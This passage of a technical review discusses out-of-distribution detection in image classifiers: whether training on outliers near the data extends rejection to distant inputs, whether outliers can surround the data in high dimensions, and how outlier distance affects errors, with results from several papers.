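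Vernekar and colleagues first trained the network on boundary outliers. With the confidence loss, the network was highly confident on many distant test points, whereas with the reject class it correctly rejected the test points. Results were similar when they changed the number of hidden units or input dimensions. They were also similar with sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, although fewer distant points then got high confidence. When they drew the training outliers from the whole square, both methods worked well, so the difference appeared only when the classifier had to extrapolate.

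This conflicts with the toy experiment of Lee and colleagues, in which the confidence loss produced low confidence across the large square. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues drew their outliers from a box that extended well beyond the data, while Vernekar and colleagues kept theirs close to the two clusters. If so, Lee and colleagues' experiment was an easier test of whether rejection extends to distant inputs than one that uses only outliers near the boundary.

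The reject class's success is also limited evidence. The test covered two well-separated clusters in a low-dimensional space, and Vernekar and colleagues present the results as plots rather than error rates. Lee and colleagues' reject class had failed badly on unseen kinds of image. Vernekar and colleagues suggest this may be because the generated outliers did not follow the edge well. But the training outliers in that comparison were pictures of house numbers, so it did not test outliers placed along the edge.

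### Tests on extremely distant inputs

Rashid and colleagues tested both methods on inputs much further away. They trained image classifiers with 300,000 varied images as auxiliary outliers, which were not confined to the edge of the training data. They made one set of distant inputs by multiplying noise images by 10,000, and another by moving noise images a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. The table shows the FPR95, averaged over five training runs. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

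| In-distribution data | Outlier exposure, scaled noise | Outlier exposure, random direction | Reject class, scaled noise | Reject class, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 56.6 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

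Outlier exposure failed almost everywhere, as the theorem predicts. The reject class did better on average, but its results varied greatly between runs. For CIFAR-10, the figures are 20.0 ± 20.0 and 40.0 ± 24.5. If the error bars are standard errors, these are exactly the values five runs would produce if one run (for the first figure) or two (for the second) accepted every distant input and the rest accepted none. The training data and method were the same in each run, so random differences in training apparently decided whether the network behaved like detector A or detector B.

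A camera cannot produce a pixel 10,000 times brighter than white, so for images, rejection at the edge has to extend only across the space of valid pixel values. Testing on such extreme values matters more for data without a natural upper limit, such as counts of failed logins.

### Failures within the range of valid images

Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, but point out that high confidence only requires one logit to be larger than the rest by enough. That can happen at a finite distance.

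Hein and colleagues checked this with random noise. They scaled up noise images until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. Then they moved each out-of-range pixel to the nearest valid value. The classifier still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images.

Training on noise outliers lowered the share of overconfident predictions, but not reliably. Hein and colleagues used a version that searches near each noise image for the image the model classifies most confidently, then lowers the model's confidence there. The share fell to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for SVHN.

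Rejection can fail to extend even a short distance. In a simpler version of their method, without the search for confident neighbours, Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about noise images. Its average confidence on new noise images was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. They then searched near each of these images for the one that the classifier was most confident about, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. Its average confidence on the images they found was 98.5%.

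The classifiers that Lee and colleagues train with generated boundary outliers have a similar weakness. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, trained such classifiers with Lee and colleagues' code. For each dataset, they searched the regions around 200 noise images for the images that gave the classifier the highest confidence. A search succeeded if the classifier was more confident on the image it found than on the median in-distribution image. The searches succeeded for none of the noise images when the classifier was trained on SVHN, 43.5% on handwritten digits, 89.5% on CIFAR-100, 99.0% on Fashion-MNIST and all of them on CIFAR-10.

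These are worst cases, but the claim is about most inputs. On ordinary noise, the CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUROC of 100%, even though nearly nine in ten searches found an image close by that it classified confidently. So rejection did extend to typical noise, but a search can find exceptions that a random sample would probably miss. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of only about 73% on ordinary noise, so its rejection did not fully extend even to inputs that nobody had searched for.

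### Detectors that use distance directly

A developer can also choose a detector whose design guarantees that rejection at the edge extends to distant inputs. The simplest such detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest training example. In the one-dimensional example, an input at 10 scores higher than the outlier at 1.5 because it is further from the data. The boundary outlier is then needed only to help set the threshold.

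A radial basis function network applies the same idea to classification. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and a bump's height at distance d from its centre is exp(−γd²), where γ controls its width. With γ = 1, the height at a distance of 3 is about 0.0001. Every logit is therefore close to zero far from all the training examples, and the softmax function gives every class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues prove this and give a formula for a sufficient distance.

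Meinke and Hein brought this property to ordinary neural classifiers. They combine a network with estimates of p_in and p_aux and compute the final class probabilities from the ideal formula for the confidence loss given above, rather than relying on training to reach it. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Every Gaussian for the outliers must be at least twice as wide as the widest one for the in-distribution data, which ensures that the estimated outlier density always dominates far from the data. This is the same remedy as widening the outliers from 0.5 to 2 in the earlier example.

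They prove that, for any small ε, no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/K beyond a certain distance from the training data. They can calculate this distance from the fitted Gaussians, and can also certify low confidence throughout a region around a given input. In the test with 200 noise images, the search always succeeded against outlier exposure but never succeeded against their method on any of the five datasets.

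Rashid and colleagues found a simpler way to fix the reject class. They compute its logit from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights, while the other logits use the features themselves. A squared quantity eventually outgrows a linear one, so in a ReLU network the reject class has the largest logit far from the data in almost every direction. The FPR95 was 0.0% in every column of their results for extremely distant inputs.

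Neither guarantee covers OOD inputs close to the data. Meinke and Hein's CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 94.2% on CIFAR-100 images, slightly below the 95.3% for outlier exposure, which has no guarantee. They also checked that the certified regions around noise images contained no training or test images.

Good performance on extremely distant inputs is also a poor guide to performance on realistic images. Rashid and colleagues compared their method with a detector that fits Gaussians to a network's learned features. The detector rejected all the extremely distant inputs, but its average FPR95 on more realistic tests was 38.0% for CIFAR-10 and 66.0% for CIFAR-100, compared with 6.0% and 25.9% for their own method.

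A Mahalanobis score in feature space increases with distance from the known classes, so rejection extends outward in that space by definition. But an input can be far from the training data in pixel space and still have familiar features. In their search, Meinke and Hein found such images near every noise image they tried, for all five datasets. The score is therefore guaranteed to reject distant inputs only if the network maps them to features far from those of the known classes.

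Some methods that use boundary outliers don't rely only on rejection spreading outward from the edge. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a detector in feature space on easy outliers, drawn uniformly from the range that a batch of training features spans, and hard outliers, generated close to the in-distribution features. The easy outliers fill in much of the space beyond the edge. There are none outside the batch's range, so the detector still has to extrapolate there.

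### When detection can be learned from in-distribution data

Theoretical work on learnability concerns when a detector can succeed with in-distribution examples alone. It is relevant to outliers that a developer generates from those examples, because such outliers add only the generator's assumptions. It does not directly cover real auxiliary outliers, which add outside information.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) define detection as learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best achievable error as its training set grows, for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions under consideration. They prove that this is impossible if all pairs are allowed, because the two distributions may overlap. Ruling out overlap does not generally make detection learnable. For detectors based on fully connected networks, they show that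 it does so only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images satisfy that condition, but the result concerns what happens as the training set grows without limit, and the number of possible images far exceeds the size of any training set. More usefully, Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images clearly differ from the training images in both class and style. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

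*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition of success, in which the number of training examples needed can depend on the distribution instead of being the same for all distributions. Even then, ruling out overlap does not make detection learnable. Any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many pairs of distributions, and an input that is OOD in one pair may be in-distribution in another.

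Detection becomes learnable if a gap of more than a known distance τ separates the in-distribution data from all OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's method considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the training examples, and accepts an input only if it is OOD in none of them. If the gap is the only assumption, the method is a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts inputs within τ of a training example and rejects all others, and it needs no outliers. If the in-distribution data also fit within a region of known maximum size, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution.

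Even without a gap, detection is learnable when in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap, provided the density of either changes smoothly enough. It is also learnable, though only under the weaker definition, if the in-distribution data have a density and fill a convex region. Convexity is hard to defend for photographs, because averaging a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog produces a double exposure rather than an ordinary photograph.

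All of these results depend on an assumption about where OOD inputs can lie or how the data are distributed. Boundary outliers can be seen as a rough way to supply such an assumption. In the opening example, the outlier at 1.5 indicates that OOD inputs may begin half a unit beyond the data. A nearest-neighbour detector could therefore use a τ below 0.5, and it would also reject the input at 10. If the assumed gap is correct, the detector never accepts an OOD input. Its errors are false alarms on in-distribution inputs that lie more than τ from every training example, and these become rarer as the training set grows.

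## Whether the examples can surround the training data

In the one-dimensional example, both detectors accepted the input at −10 because the only outlier was on the right. A second outlier at −1.5 would have fixed this, since the training data have only two sides on a line. In a plane, the outliers have to form a ring around the data, and image data have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nobody can place an outlier in every direction there, so the coverage premise depends on how well a detector trained on outliers in some directions can reject inputs in others.

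### How large the edge is

Each picture in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Suppose a developer makes an outlier by moving away from a training picture in a random direction, and an OOD input later turns up in another random direction from the same picture. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The squared cosines between any direction and 784 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a typical cosine is 1/√784, or about 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

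Such an outlier barely helps a detector with a linear score. Suppose the score rises fastest towards the outlier, and a step in that direction raises it by 1. A step of the same length towards the OOD input typically changes the score by only 0.036, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

In high dimensions, each added outlier covers very few of the directions around the training data. In a plane, three evenly spaced outliers put every direction within 60 degrees of at least one of them. In 784 dimensions, the directions within 60 degrees of a given outlier make up less than one part in 10⁵⁰ of the total, so the same coverage would take more than 10⁵⁰ outliers.

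This count treats the directions as unrelated, but a detector's features can link them. A detector that scores a picture by its distance from the average digit responds equally in every direction, so a single outlier could set its threshold. If a network has a feature that responds to any grey speck on the black background, outliers with specks in a few places would teach it to reject specks almost anywhere. The number of outliers needed therefore has to be found by experiment.

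### A generator that left gaps

Lee and colleagues plotted their GAN's samples lying around the boundary of two clusters, but the classifier guiding the GAN had already learned from outliers near those clusters. Vernekar and colleagues trained the GAN and the classifier together from the start, without those outliers, on two-dimensional data. Even after much tuning, the samples were close to the data but varied little and missed parts of the boundary. The same group reports a similar failure in three dimensions in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, with two classes of points on opposite parts of a sphere's surface.

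The GAN's loss may explain this, because it falls when a sample is close to the data and the classifier is unsure about it, wherever along the edge the sample lies. The GAN can therefore reach a low loss while producing samples in only a few places. Lee and colleagues' optional pull-away term might have spread the samples out, but the loss that Vernekar and colleagues write down does not include it. Both experiments are reported only as plots, without a measure of how much of the edge was missing. Still, a method that struggles to surround two clusters in a plane is unlikely to surround a dataset of photographs.

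### Outliers on and off the surface of the data

The second paper replaces the GAN with a method designed to cover the edge of the training data. It starts from a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns those numbers and the picture's class back into a picture. For MNIST, the paper uses eight latent variables. Changing them moves the decoded picture along the thin surface on which plausible digits lie.

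To find outliers off this surface, the method computes the decoder's Jacobian at a training picture. This is a table of how quickly each of the 784 pixels changes with each of the eight latent variables. Its eight columns are the directions that stay on the surface, at least for small steps. The directions perpendicular to all eight form a null space of 784 − 8 = 776 dimensions. An off-surface outlier is then

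x̃ = x + βv

where x is the training picture, v is a random direction of length one from the null space, and β is a random number between 0.1 and 1.

If images have three pixels and one latent variable, which only brightens the first two pixels together, the Jacobian's single column is (1, 1, 0). The null space includes (0, 0, 1), which brightens the third pixel alone, and (1, −1, 0), which brightens the first and darkens the second.

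These outliers are very close to the data in pixel distance. Even at β = 1, the root-mean-square change is only about 0.036 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the change is in the background, since background pixels vary least among the digits. A detector that learns to reject such pictures may also reject an ordinary digit from a slightly noisy scanner.

To make the outliers on the surface, the method fits a Gaussian to the latent variables of each class's training pictures and finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them. It then picks points evenly from its surface and decodes them into pictures. Since 5% of the training pictures lie outside the ellipsoid, some of the decoded pictures could well be legible digits, which would violate the first premise.

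The classifier learns to put both kinds of outlier in a reject class. The table compares its FPR95 with those of Lee and colleagues' method and an ordinary classifier that uses its confidence to score inputs. The last two in-distribution sets each contain only half the classes in their dataset, and their OOD inputs come from the other half or from elsewhere.

| In-distribution | OOD test images | No outliers | GAN outliers | On- and off-surface outliers |
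|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian noise | 99.1 | 32.2 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| Digits 0–4 | Handwritten letters | 25.3 | 22.1 | 3.7 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |
| Clothing, five classes | Clothing, other five classes | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |

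The noise result for Fashion-MNIST is good evidence that features can link directions. The ordinary classifier accepted almost all the noise images, and training on faint changes close to the data reduced that share to zero. Another test used random points on a sphere in pixel space, centered on an all-black picture and reaching as far as the most distant in-distribution picture. On these points, the same training reduced FPR95 for Fashion-MNIST from 97.2% to 0.6%. Because there are 776 directions, the researchers had expected to need many outliers for each training picture, but a few were enough.

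MNIST's noise result adds nothing, since the ordinary classifier already rejected all the noise.

The detector did worst on the test inputs nearest the training data. With digits 0 to 4 as the in-distribution data, it missed 3.7% of letters but 23.0% of the digits 5 to 9, slightly more than the ordinary classifier missed. The dimension argument may explain this. A random direction from the null space has almost nothing in common with the particular change that turns a 4 into a 9, and the decoder, which was trained only on digits 0 to 4, produces odd versions of those digits rather than new ones. The method doesn't fail on all nearby classes, though. On unfamiliar clothing, it reduced FPR95 from 73.5% to 19.7%.

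The paper attributes its advantage over the GAN to better coverage. That may be right, but the training method could also contribute, because Lee and colleagues use the confidence loss and the new method uses a reject class. The settings for the MNIST experiments were also chosen partly by how well the detector rejected printed letters, and those for Fashion-MNIST by how well it rejected handwritten letters. The 1.6% result for handwritten letters against MNIST doesn't have this problem, though the letters are fairly similar to the printed ones used for tuning. All the images are small and greyscale, and the paper leaves colour photographs to future work.

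VOS, a related generator, has had discouraging results on photographs. It draws outliers from regions of a classifier's feature space where in-distribution features are rare. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared it with other methods by fine-tuning classifiers that had already been trained. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, VOS had an FPR95 of 34.3%. The energy score, which is computed from all the logits together and needs no outliers, had 32.8%. Training with real pictures as outliers and using the same kind of score reduced the FPR95 to 18.2%. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 70.9%, 71.9% and 27.9% respectively. A generator that uses only in-distribution data lacks the information real pictures provide about directions away from that data.

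### Choosing the hardest outliers from a large pool

Many pictures in a large pool of real ones are easy to reject, so *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) selects pictures that are among the hardest for its detector to reject. Before each round of training, it draws 400,000 candidates from the pool and sorts them by the current probability of the detector's reject class, from lowest to highest. It skips a fixed share at the top of the list and trains on the next 100,000. It also makes small changes to half of each batch so that the outliers are even harder to reject.

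With no skipping, this is the closest practical version of training only on boundary outliers. The "nearest" outliers are the ones the detector is most likely to accept, even if they are far from the training data in pixels or meaning. Even then, the selected outliers make up a quarter of a varied pool rather than a thin layer around the training data.

The main experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, as the pool. The table shows the FPR95 averaged over six OOD test sets that were not deliberately altered.

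| Share of hardest candidates skipped | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 12.5% | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 25% | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| 75% | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

The hardest outliers worked best for SVHN, but not for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures in the pool. These rank among the hardest candidates but are not really outliers, so the first premise fails. When they used a pool made from ImageNet, with far fewer near-duplicates, using the hardest candidates without skipping any worked best for all three datasets.

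The paper's main result for CIFAR-100 is 32.3%, compared with 51.5% for random selection with the same training. It was obtained by leaving out the hardest half of the outliers, a setting chosen with a separate validation set. So the gain came from outliers in the middle of the ranking rather than the nearest ones.

Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can help when the in-distribution data come from a Gaussian in d dimensions. Their detectors are designed to accept everything inside a ball and reject everything outside it, however far away, so they only have to learn the ball's centre and radius. The useful outliers lie on a larger sphere around the data, where their density is at least η times what it would be if they were spread evenly. Because η must be above zero, the outliers can be sparse in places but can't leave any part of the sphere empty. Halving η quadruples the number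 of pool examples that the bound requires.

Under these conditions, outliers reduce the number of in-distribution examples needed. In one case, the number falls from the order of d^(3/4) to the order of d^(1/2), where d is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 dimensions, that is a drop from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the boundary outliers surround the data and addresses only how efficiently they can then be used.

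Always choosing the hardest candidates can neglect parts of the edge, because the detector's estimate of the boundary may be wrong. *POEM* (2022) addresses this with Thompson sampling. It fits a linear model to the network's features to separate in-distribution examples from outliers, and keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights instead of one best guess. Before each round of training, it draws one set of weights from this distribution and picks the 50,000 of 400,000 candidates closest to the resulting boundary. Different draws place the boundary differently, so the selection explores more of the edge.

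With outliers from ImageNet, *POEM* had an FPR95 of 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.4% and 20.0% for the greedy method. This means 42.0% fewer misses on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% fewer on CIFAR-100. The two methods also use different losses, which may explain part of the difference. Random selection with *POEM*'s loss had an FPR95 of 4.6% and 19.3%, so some improvement remains when the loss is the same. On CIFAR-100, however, the greedy method did no better than random selection.

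### Near outliers against varied ones

*DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison, selecting outliers that are both hard and varied. For each batch, it computes the candidates' features, scales each feature vector to length one, and sorts the candidates into as many clusters as the batch has places. It then takes the candidate with the lowest reject-class probability from each cluster. The scaling prevents long feature vectors, which tend to belong to confidently classified pictures, from dominating the clusters.

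The table shows the average FPR95 for three selection rules with the same loss. For the last row, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pre-trained on images and their captions.

| In-distribution | Pool of outliers | Hardest | Random | Hardest in each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300,000 Tiny Images | 50.2 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Reduced-size ImageNet | 8.0 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
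| Ten ImageNet classes | The other 990 classes | 52.6 | 28.5 | 20.7 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, CLIP | The other 990 classes | 7.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

Choosing only the hardest outliers was the worst rule in every row. Jiang and colleagues found that the cluster method's outliers were about as hard, meaning as close to the boundary, as the greedy method's, but much more varied. The difference between 50.2% and 24.4% is therefore mostly due to coverage.

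Near-duplicates may explain part of the greedy method's poor performance, as they did for Chen and colleagues. They are a less convincing explanation for the ten ImageNet classes, where the greedy method did far worse than random selection even though the pool consists of other classes.

Variety did not always help. With the smaller pool, the cluster method missed 59.6% of the scene photographs in Places365, while random selection missed 54.9%. The choice of pool mattered at least as much as the selection rule. Replacing the 300,000 Tiny Images with ImageNet cut the FPR95 of random selection from 39.9% to 7.6%, a larger drop than any selection rule achieved with the smaller pool.

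Zhu and colleagues create new outliers from existing ones. They change the pixels of only part of each batch, within a set limit, to raise the outlier loss as much as possible. This increases the classifier's confidence on images where it should be low, so by that measure the images move closer to the boundary.

FPR95 fell from 13.8% with ordinary outlier exposure to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. Changing the whole batch could make detection worse than changing none of it, which again suggests that outliers near the boundary do not replace the others.

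In the same tests, the greedy method and *POEM* both did worse than ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at 17.8% each on CIFAR-10. This contradicts the earlier ranking, possibly because of the loss. Random selection with an energy-based loss like *POEM*'s had 18.2% on CIFAR-10, so *POEM*'s selection made almost no difference in this setting. How the nearest outliers compare with random ones therefore depends on the pool, the loss and the training procedure.

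*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) also gives a theoretical argument for variety. It considers all the detectors that do as well as possible on the training data and outliers. One term in its error bound is the largest disagreement, on the inputs met in use, between any of these detectors and an ideal one. Adding a new kind of outlier can rule out some of these detectors but can't add any, so the term shrinks or stays the same. In the one-dimensional example, an outlier at −1.5 rules out both A and B.

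The theorem is weaker than its title may suggest. It compares a set of outliers with a larger set that contains it, so it does not apply to a comparison between 10,000 varied outliers and 10,000 near ones. It also gives only an upper bound on the error, and reducing that bound need not reduce the error itself.

An experiment by Yao and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and outliers from 1,000 categories, using fewer outlier pictures hardly affected detection. When they kept the number of pictures fixed but used fewer categories, detection became much worse for every method they tried.

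Their own method, diverseMix, makes new outliers by blending two existing ones:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

The share λ is random but tends to favour the outlier with the higher current score, which is the one the detector is more likely to accept. A high score suggests that the outlier is new to the detector, because training lowers the scores of the outliers it uses. If the two outliers have relative weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first makes up 80% of the blend on average. FPR95 was 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with *POEM*'s 2.5% and 15.1%.

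Adding noise to the outliers, changing their colours or cutting out patches did not work nearly as well. For CIFAR-100, these changes gave FPR95 values between 19.1% and 24.4%, all worse than the 16.3% for unaltered outliers. Outliers with new content seem to help more than existing outliers with a changed appearance.

Yao and colleagues also trained on 200 ImageNet classes, used the other 800 as outliers, and followed an existing benchmark's division of the test sets into near and far OOD. Ordinary outlier exposure reduced FPR95 from 70.4% to 59.1% on the near sets but left it almost unchanged on the far sets (54.5% to 55.0%), although AUROC on the far sets rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. Blending the outliers reduced FPR95 on the far sets to 48.6%, with the near sets at 59.8%. Without blending, learning to reject outliers from the same collection as the training data lowered FPR95 on similar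 inputs but not on more distant ones, which suggests that rejection does not reliably spread outward from near outliers.

### When a varied pool is hard to get

The comparisons above date from 2019 to 2024, and most used small photographs. More recent work still depends on the pool, and many applications have no large, varied pool to use. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of working machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, so a developer may have only a few kinds to train on. Translation from a less widely spoken language raises a similar problem.

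A large pool can also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained on outliers from another dataset tend to overfit the covariate shift between the two datasets. For instance, if all the outliers are slightly blurrier than the training pictures, the detector can do well in training by rejecting blurry pictures, and then accept a sharp picture of an unfamiliar object.

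Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a varied set of photographs as outliers. It became better at rejecting most test sets with new classes, but not MNIST digits, probably because the digits look so unlike photographs. Most people would consider a white digit on a black background further from CIFAR-10 than another photograph is, so this is another case where the improvement did not extend to more distant inputs. The training also made the classifier less accurate on shifted versions of the classes it knew.

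Even a large pool of images may contain few that help detect OOD inputs that differ from the known classes only in small details. *BootOOD* (2025) raises this concern and instead makes artificial outlier features from the in-distribution features. This avoids mismatched images, but it is again difficult to guess where OOD inputs will lie.

Another method, MixOE, blends outliers with in-distribution pictures, which moves the outliers closer to the data. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) develops a variant that blends logits. MixOE has had mixed results on broader tests. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 35.3%, worse than the 27.7% for ordinary outlier exposure. In Yao and colleagues' test with 200 ImageNet classes, it was worse than ordinary outlier exposure on near inputs (68.4% against 59.1%) and better on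 far ones (50.5% against 55.0%). This is the opposite of what one would expect from moving the outliers closer.

Some recent methods change what the detector learns from each outlier. *AOE* (2026) argues that requiring the detector to give every class equal probability on every outlier is too strict, because it also reduces the difference in confidence between in-distribution and OOD inputs. It instead uses less even target probabilities and adjusts them during training. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes RecOE, which learns subspaces of the network's features, and tests it with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as outliers. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, RecOE lowered FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but it also lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%. The paper takes this as a sign that the method does not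 depend solely on a varied pool. Even with outliers from hundreds of other ImageNet classes, both detectors accepted more than 60% of the OOD inputs at the usual threshold.

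## How the answer depends on the distance of the examples

Even when outliers surround the data, their distance from it matters. Some may be ordinary inputs if they are too close, and OOD inputs can fall between them and the data if they are too far out. A calculation with Gaussians shows how distance and direction each affect a detector's errors.

### A worked example

Suppose the in-distribution inputs follow N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer trains a detector on equal numbers of these inputs and of outliers from N(a′,1). The ideal detector rejects every input above a′/2, the midpoint between the means, where the two densities are equal. The table shows this detector's errors for three values of a′ and three sources of OOD inputs.

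| Outlier mean a′ | Threshold | In-distribution inputs rejected | Misses from N(3,1) | Misses from N(10,1) | Misses from N(−3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | almost none | nearly all |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | almost none | nearly all |
| 8 | 4 | 0.003% | 84% | almost none | nearly all |

With a′ = 3, rejection extends outward as claimed, and the detector catches almost everything from N(10,1). But it misses nearly everything from N(−3,1) because it had no outliers on that side. With a′ = 8, the detector misses 84% of inputs from N(3,1) because they fall into the gap. With a′ = 1, the gap is gone, but the detector rejects almost a third of ordinary inputs.

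Suppose the developer replaces these thresholds with one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The new threshold is 1.645 in all three rows, regardless of the distance of the outliers, because 95% of inputs from N(0,1) lie below that value. Each detector then misses 8.8% of inputs from N(3,1), almost none from N(10,1) and nearly all from N(−3,1).

This happens because the ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, which works out as

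a′x − a′²/2

For any positive a′, this score rises with x, so all three detectors rank inputs in the same order. A negative a′ would reverse the order, and the detector would then catch 91% of inputs from N(−3,1) but miss nearly all those from N(3,1).

With more than one dimension, the direction of the outliers can also partly match that of the OOD inputs. The score then depends on how far an input lies along the line from the centre of the data to the centre of the outliers. For OOD inputs centred at a distance of 3 from the data, with the threshold again at 1.645, the detector misses 8.8% if they lie in the same direction as the outliers, 17% if the angle between the two directions is 30 degrees, 56% at 60 degrees and 95% at 90 degrees.

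The result depends on the outliers having the same spread as the data. The outliers in the earlier example were narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With those outliers, the score peaks at 4a′/3 and falls beyond it, so moving them changes the ranking even after the developer resets the threshold.

### What this means for reported results

FPR95 uses a threshold set in this way, and AUROC uses no threshold. The three detectors in the table would therefore get identical results on either metric, even though, as trained, one rejects 31% of ordinary inputs and another misses 84% of the inputs from N(3,1).

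FPR95 is a reasonable way to compare detectors, because a developer can reset the threshold with in-distribution data alone. But some systems keep the threshold that was set during training, for example by rejecting an input whenever the reject class has the highest probability. A low FPR95 doesn't guarantee that such a system works well.

If FPR95 changes when an experiment varies the distance of the outliers, the detector must be ranking inputs differently, because a badly placed threshold can't explain the change.

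### A theorem in favour of near outliers

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, use the same Gaussian model to argue for outliers near the data. They are interested in detectors that withstand an adversary, who may move any input by up to a small distance ε to get it misclassified. The in-distribution data follow a Gaussian centred at zero, in any number of dimensions. The training outliers are centred at a′ and the OOD inputs met in use at a, with an angle θ between the two directions. All three have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The error of the best detector for the training data is

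1 − Φ(‖a′‖/2 − ε) + 1 − Φ(‖a‖ cos θ − ‖a′‖/2 − ε)

where Φ(z) is the share of N(0,1) below z, and ‖a‖ and ‖a′‖ are the distances of the two centres from zero. The first half of the formula is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects, and the second half is the share of OOD inputs it misses. The formula adds the two shares, so the average error is half as large.

By the theorem, this error grows as the training outliers move farther away, when a and θ are fixed. If both kinds of outlier lie in the same direction, with ‖a‖ = 3 and ε = 0.5, the sum rises from 32% at ‖a′‖ = 3 to 93% at ‖a′‖ = 8.

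The conclusion assumes that the training outliers are at least as far from the data as the OOD inputs met in use, and it can reverse if they are closer. With no adversary and OOD inputs at ‖a‖ = 3, the sum is 13% when the training outliers are at ‖a′‖ = 3 but 31% when they are at ‖a′‖ = 1, because the detector then rejects many ordinary inputs. When the outliers and the OOD inputs lie in the same direction, the best distance for the outliers is that of the OOD inputs, but a developer usually doesn't know that distance.

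The proof also requires ε to be at most ‖a‖ cos θ, so the angle must be less than 90 degrees. At larger angles, moving the outliers further away slightly reduces the error, because the detector misses most OOD inputs anyway and a more distant threshold causes fewer false alarms.

The increase in error comes entirely from the threshold, which stays midway between the data and the training outliers. If the developer resets the threshold, the error no longer depends on ‖a′‖. Mirzaei and colleagues use AUROC in their experiments, and AUROC doesn't depend on ‖a′‖ in this model either. The theorem therefore can't explain why near outliers did better in those experiments.

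A second theorem in *RODEO* concerns the diversity of the training outliers, and its conclusion is less sensitive to the threshold. The OOD inputs lie at a known distance α from the centre of the data, in a direction that an opponent chooses after training. Each Gaussian has a spread close to zero. If all the training outliers come from one Gaussian, the opponent picks the opposite direction and the detector misses every OOD input there, so its average error is 50%, no better than guessing. If the outliers instead come from infinitely many Gaussians, centred evenly over a sphere of radius α, the ideal detector rejects everything outside a sphere of radius α/2, and its worst-case error is zero. This is the strictest form of the coverage premise, and the theorem doesn't show how closely a finite number of outliers can approximate it.

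### Why distance matters for real detectors

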